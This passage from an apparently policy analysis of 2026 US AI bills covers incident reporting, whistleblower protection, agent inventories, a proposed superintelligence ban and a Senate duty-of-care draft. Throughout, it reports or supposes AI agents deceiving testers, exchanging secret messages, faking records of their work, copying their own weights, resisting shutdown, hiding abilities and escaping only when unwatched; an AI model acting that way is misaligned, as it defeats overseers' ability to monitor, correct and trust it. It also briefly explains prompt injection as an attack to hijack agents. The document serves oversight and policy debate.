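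Butler told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct clash between state and federal rules, as they normally do. This could reduce the conflict, because states would have less reason to add their own rules and companies might end up with something close to a single standard. But a single standard would not be guaranteed, and the federal rules would have to be stricter than many Republicans want.

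A temporary ceiling seems a better basis for a deal. It could cover only duties that federal law already imposes on the same company, and expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. During that time developers would have a single set of rules, and states would keep each protection until its replacement was working. Lieu would have to accept a ceiling for three years, which he has said he won't do.

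Waiting will probably make a deal harder, because every new state law gives developers another reason to want a federal ceiling and adds a protection that state lawmakers would lose under one. None of the three panelists expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia plans to bring HB 286 back in Utah's next session. Democrats won six more governorships in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

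## Bills on incident reports, whistleblowers and AI agents

Congress could pass some narrower AI bills without settling the dispute over preemption. These bills would give overseers better information about developers or help organizations track the AI agents on their own networks, but they would not let an official stop a model. Most have moved no faster than the larger bills.

### Moran's incident reporting bill

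Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9477 on June 25, 2026, a month before his kill switch bill. His office said the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed Moran, a Republican, as the only sponsor and the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary could base this on what a model can do, so coverage need not depend on computing power or revenue. A covered developer would have to report to Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of the following had occurred:

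- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its testers or operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access;
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model's own attempt to copy them out;
- abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- an ability, shown "when unprompted", to speed up or automate AI research in ways that could have serious consequences;
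- abilities that could help people get chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; or
- a near miss, in which only luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious harm.

Three of these six categories concern what a model can do rather than incidents, despite the bill's title. If a developer's own tests showed that a model could plan an attack on a city's water system, it would have to tell the Commerce Department even if nobody had misused the model.

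The category on AI research covers only agents that have shown the ability "when unprompted". Engineers normally assign an agent its research tasks, so the category might miss an agent that did most of a company's research on request. Moran could fix this by deleting "when unprompted".

The bill also has a gap for new models, because it covers only those the Secretary has designated. If the rules designate every model above a certain level of ability, a new model will be covered as soon as it reaches that level. But if they list models by name, a developer would not have to report on a dangerous model that officials had never heard of.

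The first category also excludes behavior that testers deliberately provoked, but only if the model is not in production use and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in production. The developer would have to make that judgment first, and it would have an obvious incentive to blame a worrying result on the test.

The Secretary would have to tell Congress about imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm within 48 hours, and about other reports within 30 days. The notices would go to both parties' leaders in each chamber and to the chairs of six committees, but not to those committees' senior minority members. A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $2 million a day.

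### What Commerce could do with a report

If a developer reported that an agent had tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, Commerce could subpoena the company's records and share the report with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but it could not order the company to stop running the agent. The Secretary could "require corrective action" only to enforce the reporting rules, for example by making the company hand over records it had left out.

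The bill also exempts reports from public records requests and keeps them out of lawsuits against the company that filed them. No federal, state or local government could use a report to regulate or penalize the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Anyone who finds the same evidence independently could still use it. These limits are presumably meant to encourage companies to report more frankly.

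A large exception would let federal agencies, but not state officials, use a report to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department might therefore restrict a model under export law, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, after learning of a dangerous ability from the developer's report. The exception would make reports more useful to federal officials, but it could make developers more reluctant to volunteer details.

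A reporting duty can also change how a developer builds its models before any official reads a report. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* discussed a similar duty in the FRONTIER Act. It argued that a lab that must report every escape has a reason to build models that don't try to escape, but warned that the lab might instead teach its models to try only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall either way, so Commerce could not treat a fall as proof that models had become safer. It would need other evidence, and some of the best would come from employees.

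### Employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise not to criticize the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and said it would not enforce the promises. Weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn". They said ordinary whistleblower laws focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

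*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a company whose tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks if someone tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. The company adds protections that its own employees think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. It is unclear whether this is illegal. An employee who told the government about it in confidence could lose her job and might have no legal remedy.

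Before California enacted SB 53, its whistleblower statute was the most important protection for employees of frontier developers, and it covered only reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. Most other AI workers still lack protection for reporting dangers that don't involve lawbreaking.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025 with two other Republicans (Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz). Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, with Ted Lieu. BillTrack50 (2025) lists eight House sponsors, two of them Republicans.

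Under the bill, a worker could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees already have similar protection when they warn of dangers, and railroad workers can report hazardous conditions.

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker whose report turns out to be wrong would be protected only if they had reasonably believed it. This is a little stricter than Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests, which says a worker would only have to act in good faith. Test results showing that a model evades monitoring would probably qualify as a specific danger, but a general fear that a future model might do so probably would not.

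The worker could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or someone inside the company with the power to act. The bill does not protect people who talk to reporters. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants it to cover public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. That change would help workers whom officials ignored, but it would also make trade secrets and details of dangerous abilities more likely to leak. The need for the change seems modest, because a member of Congress who receives a warning can make it public.

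A dismissed engineer would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years would receive $1.2 million in back pay, before interest.

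The bill gives a whistleblower up to six years to sue, but she must first complain to the Labor Department. That complaint follows the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law, which allow only 90 days, so an engineer who waited four months might lose her claim. AIWI also objects that the bill offers no relief until a worker has won. The same procedures partly address this objection, because they let the Labor Department order a worker's reinstatement after a preliminary finding.

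Companies could not use a contract, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration, to make workers give up these rights. A promise like the one OpenAI sought could no longer stop a former employee from warning an agency, but it might still stop her from criticizing the company in the press.

The whistleblower bill would work especially well alongside Moran's. If a developer hid an incident it had to report, it would break federal law, so an employee who revealed this would not have to show that the danger was substantial. The government could also use the employee's evidence against the company, because it would not come from the company's own report.

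Grassley called whistleblowers one of the best ways to help Congress keep pace with the industry, according to the Office of Sen. Coons (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that signed a letter supporting the bill. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, partly because industry had put up little resistance.

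A bill with little opposition can still fail if no committee chair treats it as urgent. The House Education and Workforce Committee had not held a markup by November 26, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred his bill to its health and labor committee, where he does not control the agenda.

### Finding agents on a network

The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on organizations that use AI agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to publish guidance on agents within a year of enactment. The bill's sponsors, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, later proposed mandatory testing by the NSA.

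A hospital's scheduling vendor might add an agent to its software that can read patient records, without the hospital's IT staff knowing. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes standards under which the hospital would keep a continuous inventory of agents and verify who built and operates each one. It would watch for data theft, agents exceeding their limits, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an agent. The staff could revoke an agent's access at any time.

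This gives people more direct control than a report to the federal government does, because the hospital could itself cut off the agent. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Such logs would make it harder for an agent or its vendor to hide what happened.

The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the sponsors say federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the safeguards when buying and using agents. The government buys so much software that some vendors might adopt the standards for all their customers. A criminal's agent could give a false identity, so the standards would do more to keep authorized agents within their limits than to stop attacks. However, they could help networks reject agents that cannot prove who operates them.

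The security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox support the bill, as does GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names. All three could sell more if customers had to track and identify agents. Infoblox praised the idea of building the standards on the domain name system, which is a large part of its business. NIST would have to make sure the standards did not favor particular companies' products.

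Gottheimer's office said he and Lawler introduced the bill on September 9, but the press release gives no bill number. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed the bill as announced but not formally introduced.

### The American Leadership in AI Act

Lieu and Obernolte put several less contentious ideas into H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act, which they introduced on April 27, 2026. Many of these ideas came from their House task force's December 2024 report. The parts most relevant to human control would help the government track AI vulnerabilities, support whistleblowers, and have NIST promote best practices for safety and security.

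Much of the rest of the bill concerns other subjects. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) describes the bill's six titles, which cover standards, research, federal agencies' use of AI, workers and small businesses, AI-enabled crime, and education. For example, the bill would strengthen legal remedies for deepfake victims and offer tax deductions to employers that provide cybersecurity education.

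Combining proposals into one bill can help a minor proposal that would never get floor time alone. It also gives more committees a reason to delay the whole bill, which is partly why PYMNTS called H.R. 8516 "something of a placeholder" until the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast reported that H.R. 8516 had not had a markup by late November.

### What aviation and cybersecurity suggest

Aviation shows that an agency can do useful work with reports even if it has no power over the people who send them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report mistakes and near misses. It removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not fine a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

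However, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft when NASA's warnings are serious enough, and no federal agency has a comparable power designed for AI models. NASA also receives reports directly from pilots and air traffic controllers, whereas Moran's bill would require reports only from companies. An engineer may notice a near miss that her managers dismiss as a minor bug, so a confidential channel for individual employees would be useful. The whistleblower bill would protect her from retaliation but would not create such a channel.

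Another House bill, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9333, is closer to the aviation model because it would have NIST collect voluntary reports of flaws in AI systems. Its sponsors are Democrat Deborah Ross of North Carolina, Republican Jeff Hurd of Colorado, and Don Beyer. Voluntary reports may be franker, but the developers with the most to hide can choose not to report.

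Moran's bill more closely resembles a 2022 law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Both limit how regulators can use the reports. CISA can use the cyber incident reports to warn other likely victims, who may be able to fix the same weakness before anyone attacks them.

If one AI developer found that its agents had got around a common monitoring tool, other developers could learn from it in the same way. Moran's bill lets Commerce share reports with other agencies but does not set up a way to warn other developers. Such warnings would be easy to add, as long as Commerce removed trade secrets before sending them.

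Reporting under the cyber law has also been slow to begin. Companies would have to report only after CISA finished the detailed rules, and the agency missed the law's October 2025 deadline. H.R. 9477 has the same weakness, because developers would have no obligations until Commerce designated the first models.

Bullock and Arnold point to securities law as evidence that whistleblowers are valuable. The Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. But the commission can punish the companies that whistleblowers expose, and it pays for useful tips. The AI bill provides for neither, so its results would probably be more modest.

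### Whether information leads to control

Many critics doubt that information alone is enough. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model "without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". She was discussing White House plans to examine models before release, but a report that nobody can act on has the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government must always keep the authority to act, even if private firms eventually take over checking developers.

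A reporting law could also let members of Congress tell voters that they had dealt with AI, even though the law changed very little. Companies could accept it without giving up much, and congressional leaders could then argue for waiting a few years to see what the reports showed. Senator Kennedy rejected Rand Paul's proposed study for much the same reason.

Supporters can reply that better information would help Congress decide what powers to grant. Lawmakers now have to guess how often models hide their actions, which safeguards fail and how quickly companies notice. An official who orders a shutdown will also need evidence to defend the order in court. If the reports showed that serious incidents were rare and that developers caught them early, some supporters of a strict law might decide that a milder one was enough.

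The reply is convincing if the facts reach the people who need them. Under H.R. 9477, only a few congressional leaders and committee chairs would be sure to learn of the reports, and the bill does not require Commerce to publish a summary or recommend new laws. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is better in this respect because it would require a plan for permanent oversight based on its test results. Moran could add a requirement that Commerce publish a yearly count of incidents by type, with advice on what Congress should do about them.

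Information is also much less useful if officials cannot keep up with it. OpenAI has proposed compulsory testing in which the government's testers could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that this requirement would constrain developers only as much as the testers' capacity allowed. Commerce would likewise need people who could tell a serious report from a trivial one, and H.R. 9477 provides no money to hire them.

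On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules.

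The Commerce Secretary could also block a release, so officials could respond to a report of a dangerous model with an order, without first having to find a suitable export rule.

Maloy's statement is more cautious than Jacobs's. She said companies should "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems are widely used, and she praised the clear rules and outside checks, but she did not mention penalties or emergency orders. That may be only a matter of emphasis, but if it reflects a real difference, other Republicans will accept the reporting and auditing duties more easily than the power to stop a model. The three members had not published bill text when they released the outline, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees.

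## The proposed ban on superintelligence and the limits of agreement

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar also want people to stay in control of AI, but they would ban superintelligence. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also names Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona as an original sponsor. Casar and Ansari are Democrats, and Sanders is an independent who caucuses with them, whereas the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act each began with a lead sponsor from both parties.

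The bills went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an AP report carried by the Los Angeles Times, described the bills as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Its definition covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

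*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar, had used a broader definition. It included AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23 the sponsors had dropped "match", which makes the ban less likely to apply to models already in use. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition, like the summary's, includes systems that only match people.

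The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability of systems to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

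Separate rules would apply to "advanced" AI, generally meaning any system that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The head of a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this bill's threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was not already released.

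After the pause, a company that wanted to build an advanced model would first send the department a plan. The department would monitor the system throughout its life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands. The company would need final approval before releasing the model to the public. Hawley and Blumenthal gave up on this kind of licensing after 2023, and Trump's June executive order ruled it out.

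People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reported. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as a legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter.

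### The case for a ban

Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* quotes Casar describing superintelligence as AI that goes beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off". If he is right, a law that requires an off switch cannot make such a system safe. The switch works only if the system can't first disable it, hide from the people watching it or copy itself somewhere else. A system that could outwit people in most fields might do all three, so the last reliable chance to stop it would be before anyone built it.

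The sponsors cite the summer's breaches in support of the ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, emphasized the secret messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged and said the company took "nearly two weeks" to discover the breach. OpenAI's dates suggest it took nine days from the start of the attack.

Either delay is alarming, but OpenAI contained the agents once it knew about them. The incident is good evidence that developers can fail to notice what their systems are doing, but weaker evidence that an off switch would fail, and the argument for a ban depends on the off switch failing. The sponsors are predicting what more capable systems will do, and they can reasonably answer that waiting for direct evidence would mean waiting for a system that nobody could stop.

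Some people who work on these systems agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told AP that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The views of a few employees don't show what most researchers think, but these employees have more to lose from a ban than most of its supporters.

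The sponsors also argue that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Casar said that letting companies choose their own level of risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

People who favor managed development, such as Moran and Lieu, can accept much of this and still oppose a ban. They expect methods of control to improve along with the systems, and they expect regulators to catch a dangerous model through testing and monitoring before it becomes impossible to stop. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the kill switch bill, told Roll Call that he gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

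The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone would notice the danger in time. If AI abilities grow gradually and tests can measure them, regulators could halt development at a safe point without banning anything in advance. If a model can become much more capable within a single training run, or can hide its abilities, regulators might find out too late. A ban also has this problem, because the new department would have to recognize a forbidden system before a company finished building it. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose would therefore depend on good testing almost as much as their opponents' approach does.

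### Where the line falls

Suppose a company plans a model that it expects to beat most people at programming, medical diagnosis and legal research, but could not run a small shop for a month. Whether the model "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" depends on how one counts domains and whether the model is compared with an average person or the best specialist. The company would not know for certain what the model could do until after training it.

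An unclear boundary is more serious in this bill than in a reporting law, because a mistake could send someone to prison. Courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give people fair notice of what is illegal. The recklessness requirement would protect a developer who honestly misjudged a model, and the department's review of plans would let companies ask in advance. Congress could also protect any company that followed an approved plan, unless it had misled the department.

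The precursor rules may already apply to some current models. In July, OpenAI's agents faked some records of what they had done, which looks like deceiving humans. AI agents also write code that developers use to build new models, which might count as AI modifying its own functions. If the sponsors want to forbid only dangerous forms of this behavior, they need to specify how much deception or self-modification to allow.

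The computing threshold is clearer, but it would cover many existing models. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that much computing power to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The European Union imposes extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models above the same threshold, but Sanders and Casar would ban any changes to models above it. Read literally, the pause would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a weakness in its safeguards, like the one that worried officials in June. An exception for safety fixes would remove this problem, though regulators would have to make sure companies did not use it to add new abilities.

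A low threshold has one advantage. With better algorithms, the systems the sponsors fear could soon fall below a high threshold. The secretary could lower the threshold each year, but only after someone held the job.

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar answered this kind of concern by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Many specialized medical models need far less computing power than the threshold. But Castro's objection still applies to the large general models that scientists also use, which would stop improving during the pause.

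### China and a pause without a treaty

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (quoted in WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). Trump told the United Nations that month that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins". On this view, a pause would only change who builds the most powerful system.

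Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, using tools such as export controls. Sanders wanted Trump to begin with a treaty at his September summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He told AP that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and "I think we can do that again now."

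The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports the pause. Under the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, both countries destroyed a whole class of missiles, and inspectors from each side checked the other's progress. Reagan gave up American missiles only after Gorbachev had agreed to give up Soviet ones, whereas the bill's pause would begin whether or not China agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

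The sponsors could answer that the United States is far enough ahead to stop first. Trump himself said that the country was leading China "by a lot", and a country with a long lead loses little by stopping for a few months. This argument depends on the pause being short, but the bill sets no end date. If the pause outlasted the American lead, the United States would have given up its advantage and might also have less to offer in negotiations.

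Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked for a more limited agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which could work without either country giving up advanced AI. Such an agreement might also be a necessary first step toward a ban, since neither government would trust a ban it could not verify.

### A department to end the pause

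The size of the new department matters mainly because the pause would last until the department was ready. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it combined 22 existing agencies, so the new secretary began with a large staff. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would start with little more than the Commerce Department's small testing center.

The department would have to hire scarce experts, set up a scientific advisory board and write rules for a whole industry before anyone could train another large model. "Fully staffed" is a poor condition for ending a pause, because most agencies always have some vacancies. A president could extend the pause by leaving jobs empty, or shorten it by appointing a secretary who approved weak rules quickly. Trump, who opposes a slowdown, would choose the secretary until January 2029.

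Casar's best argument for a strong regulator is that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". But a regulator does not have to be a cabinet department. Congress could give the first rules to an existing agency and set the pause to end on a fixed date unless lawmakers voted to extend it. Companies would then know how long they had to wait, though they might lobby for delay and wait for the pause to expire.

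### Bannon, Blackburn and the Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, the week before Sanders introduced his bill, the Future of Life Institute held an all-day event in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. WKAR reported that nearly 300 people attended. The institute had published 33 principles in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies should answer for its effects. Those principles are broad enough to attract people who disagree on many other issues. The speaker list that Axios published included a teachers' union president, a Catholic archbishop, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic over safety.

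Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, spoke right after Sanders. "We're not doomers," he said. "But we aren't gonna give these guys carte blanche." In October 2025, he and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. He is therefore closer to Sanders on this goal than most elected Republicans are.

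Bannon disagrees with Sanders about how to slow AI down. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Bannon thought Congress would take too long. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said. A president could restrict some models quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June, but could not create a cabinet department or a new crime by executive order.

Bannon also wants to cut China off from American chips and knowledge, and to remove Chinese nationals from AI laboratories. "Kick them out," he said. Sanders wants a treaty, which would probably require inspectors and scientists from both countries to work together. Limits on chips could give China a reason to negotiate, but Bannon's plan would make it harder to check whether either side was keeping to an agreement.

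Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican behind the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft, was also listed as a speaker. Five days after the assembly, in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, Blackburn (2026) cited Coxon's warning that AI could escape human control and described the same July breach that Sanders uses to argue for a ban. She called Americans "rightly alarmed" and said it was "far past time for Congress to act".

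In her op-ed, she calls for "one rulebook for AI" and for America to win "the global race for AI supremacy", but she does not propose a pause or a ban. She regrets that Congress did not pass "light-touch rules" for the online world years ago. She also welcomed a bipartisan Senate effort to keep AI under human control. For superintelligence, her own draft relies on Energy Department tests and on collecting data about incidents, according to an endorsement in Clarksville Online's *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026).

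Blackburn's position is consistent if one thinks careful testing will keep American systems under control. It is harder to defend if Coxon is right, because a country gains nothing by building a system it can't control. Sanders's position is harder to defend if regulators could learn to control superintelligence, because a permanent ban would then needlessly give up its benefits.

The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, but her fellow Democrat Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie oppose one. Members of both parties support requiring companies to be able to stop a system, but far fewer support banning them from building it.

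A conditional ban might attract somewhat more support. The statement Bannon signed calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. In a poll released with that statement, 30% of American adults said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% said it should wait until someone confirmed it could be made safe and controllable. The second group might support a ban that could end, but Sanders and Casar have proposed a permanent one.

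Even a conditional ban would need a president willing to sign it. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Trump had just renamed all AI "super intelligence", and Common Dreams concluded that he did not know the term already had a narrower meaning.

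## The Senate leadership draft and the votes a law would need

While Bernie Sanders was preparing his ban in September 2026, three senators were negotiating a milder bill that seemed more likely to pass. They were Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that her sources considered the bill the only viable option before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week.

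The negotiators' jobs probably explain much of this confidence. Cruz could schedule a markup and Thune could give the bill time on the Senate floor, powers that the sponsors of most other AI bills lacked.

The talks had stalled by the end of September. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz had said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. The senators do not appear to have introduced the bill by early December, and no text is public. Most of what outsiders know about the draft comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists, who described it while it was still changing.

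### What the aides described

The draft would have given AI developers a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. In negligence law, this means an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

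The draft would have allowed the Commerce Secretary to ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, and to send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators also hoped to let the government block the release of an unsafe model and to let the company challenge that decision in federal court. They had not settled how far the power to block releases would go.

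Suppose the Secretary asked a company to show that its new model would not help someone make a dangerous virus. The company would send its test results, and federal auditors might run their own tests and disagree. If the Secretary then blocked the model, the company could sue. A model can be out of date within a year, so a company that could not sell its model during the lawsuit could win in court and still lose most of the model's value.

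Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". A flexible standard can keep up with new technology, but a company may not know what the law requires until a court rules. Companies might also argue that a precaution is unreasonable because none of their competitors take it, but courts do not have to accept that argument. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them.

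### Whether it covered loss of control

Cruz wrote on X that the bill would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". His description does not mention loss of control. Read literally, the description would cover an AI system that escaped its developer and helped build a biological weapon, but only because of the weapon. It would not cover a system that copied itself to other servers and resisted being shut down, or the kind of cyberattack that first alarmed Congress.

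Klobuchar described the scope more broadly, as "the greatest risks posed by AI models". One of the Senate aides gave nuclear and biological weapons only as examples, which suggests a longer list. The bill would have covered a model that evades its developer's control if the negotiators had borrowed the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but that can't be known without a text. Cruz evidently did not see loss of control as the bill's main purpose.

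The draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks, so a narrow scope would at least have left more state laws in force. If those risks were only biological and nuclear, a state could probably have kept its rules on systems that escape human control.

### The September letter

Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to all senators, including Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, on September 16. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it alongside groups that work mainly on AI.

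They asked senators to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also wanted compulsory independent audits and federal standards that states could exceed. They called these the minimum they would expect from a federal law.

A duty of care might not have met the groups' first demand. A company could choose its own precautions, and the government would judge them afterwards. With binding standards, officials would decide in advance what a company had to do, for example how to isolate agents during a hacking test. Outsiders could check a company against those standards, and enforcement would depend less on one secretary's idea of what is reasonable. But officials would have to know enough to write good standards and would have to revise them often.

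The letter also complained that companies had not been fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". A bill limited to biological and nuclear threats would have done little about that complaint.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on September 9 that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on national safety regulation. He asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection", Gold reported.

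A single national standard could spare OpenAI from state requirements such as the Illinois audit. Passing it in 2026 would also have helped the company, because the Republican Congress was already discussing how to override state laws and Democrats looked likely to win the House in November. But OpenAI did not get everything it wanted from the draft, because the Senate negotiators were trying to give the government the power to block a release. OpenAI's own proposal for compulsory testing would not have given testers that power.

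Lehane's concern may well have been sincere, given what OpenAI's agents had done in July, but his advice about perfection is harder to accept. If Congress passes a weak law that also overrides state laws, Congress may take years to strengthen it. The signers of the September letter would also not have considered binding standards a mere refinement.

### Anthropic's draft bill

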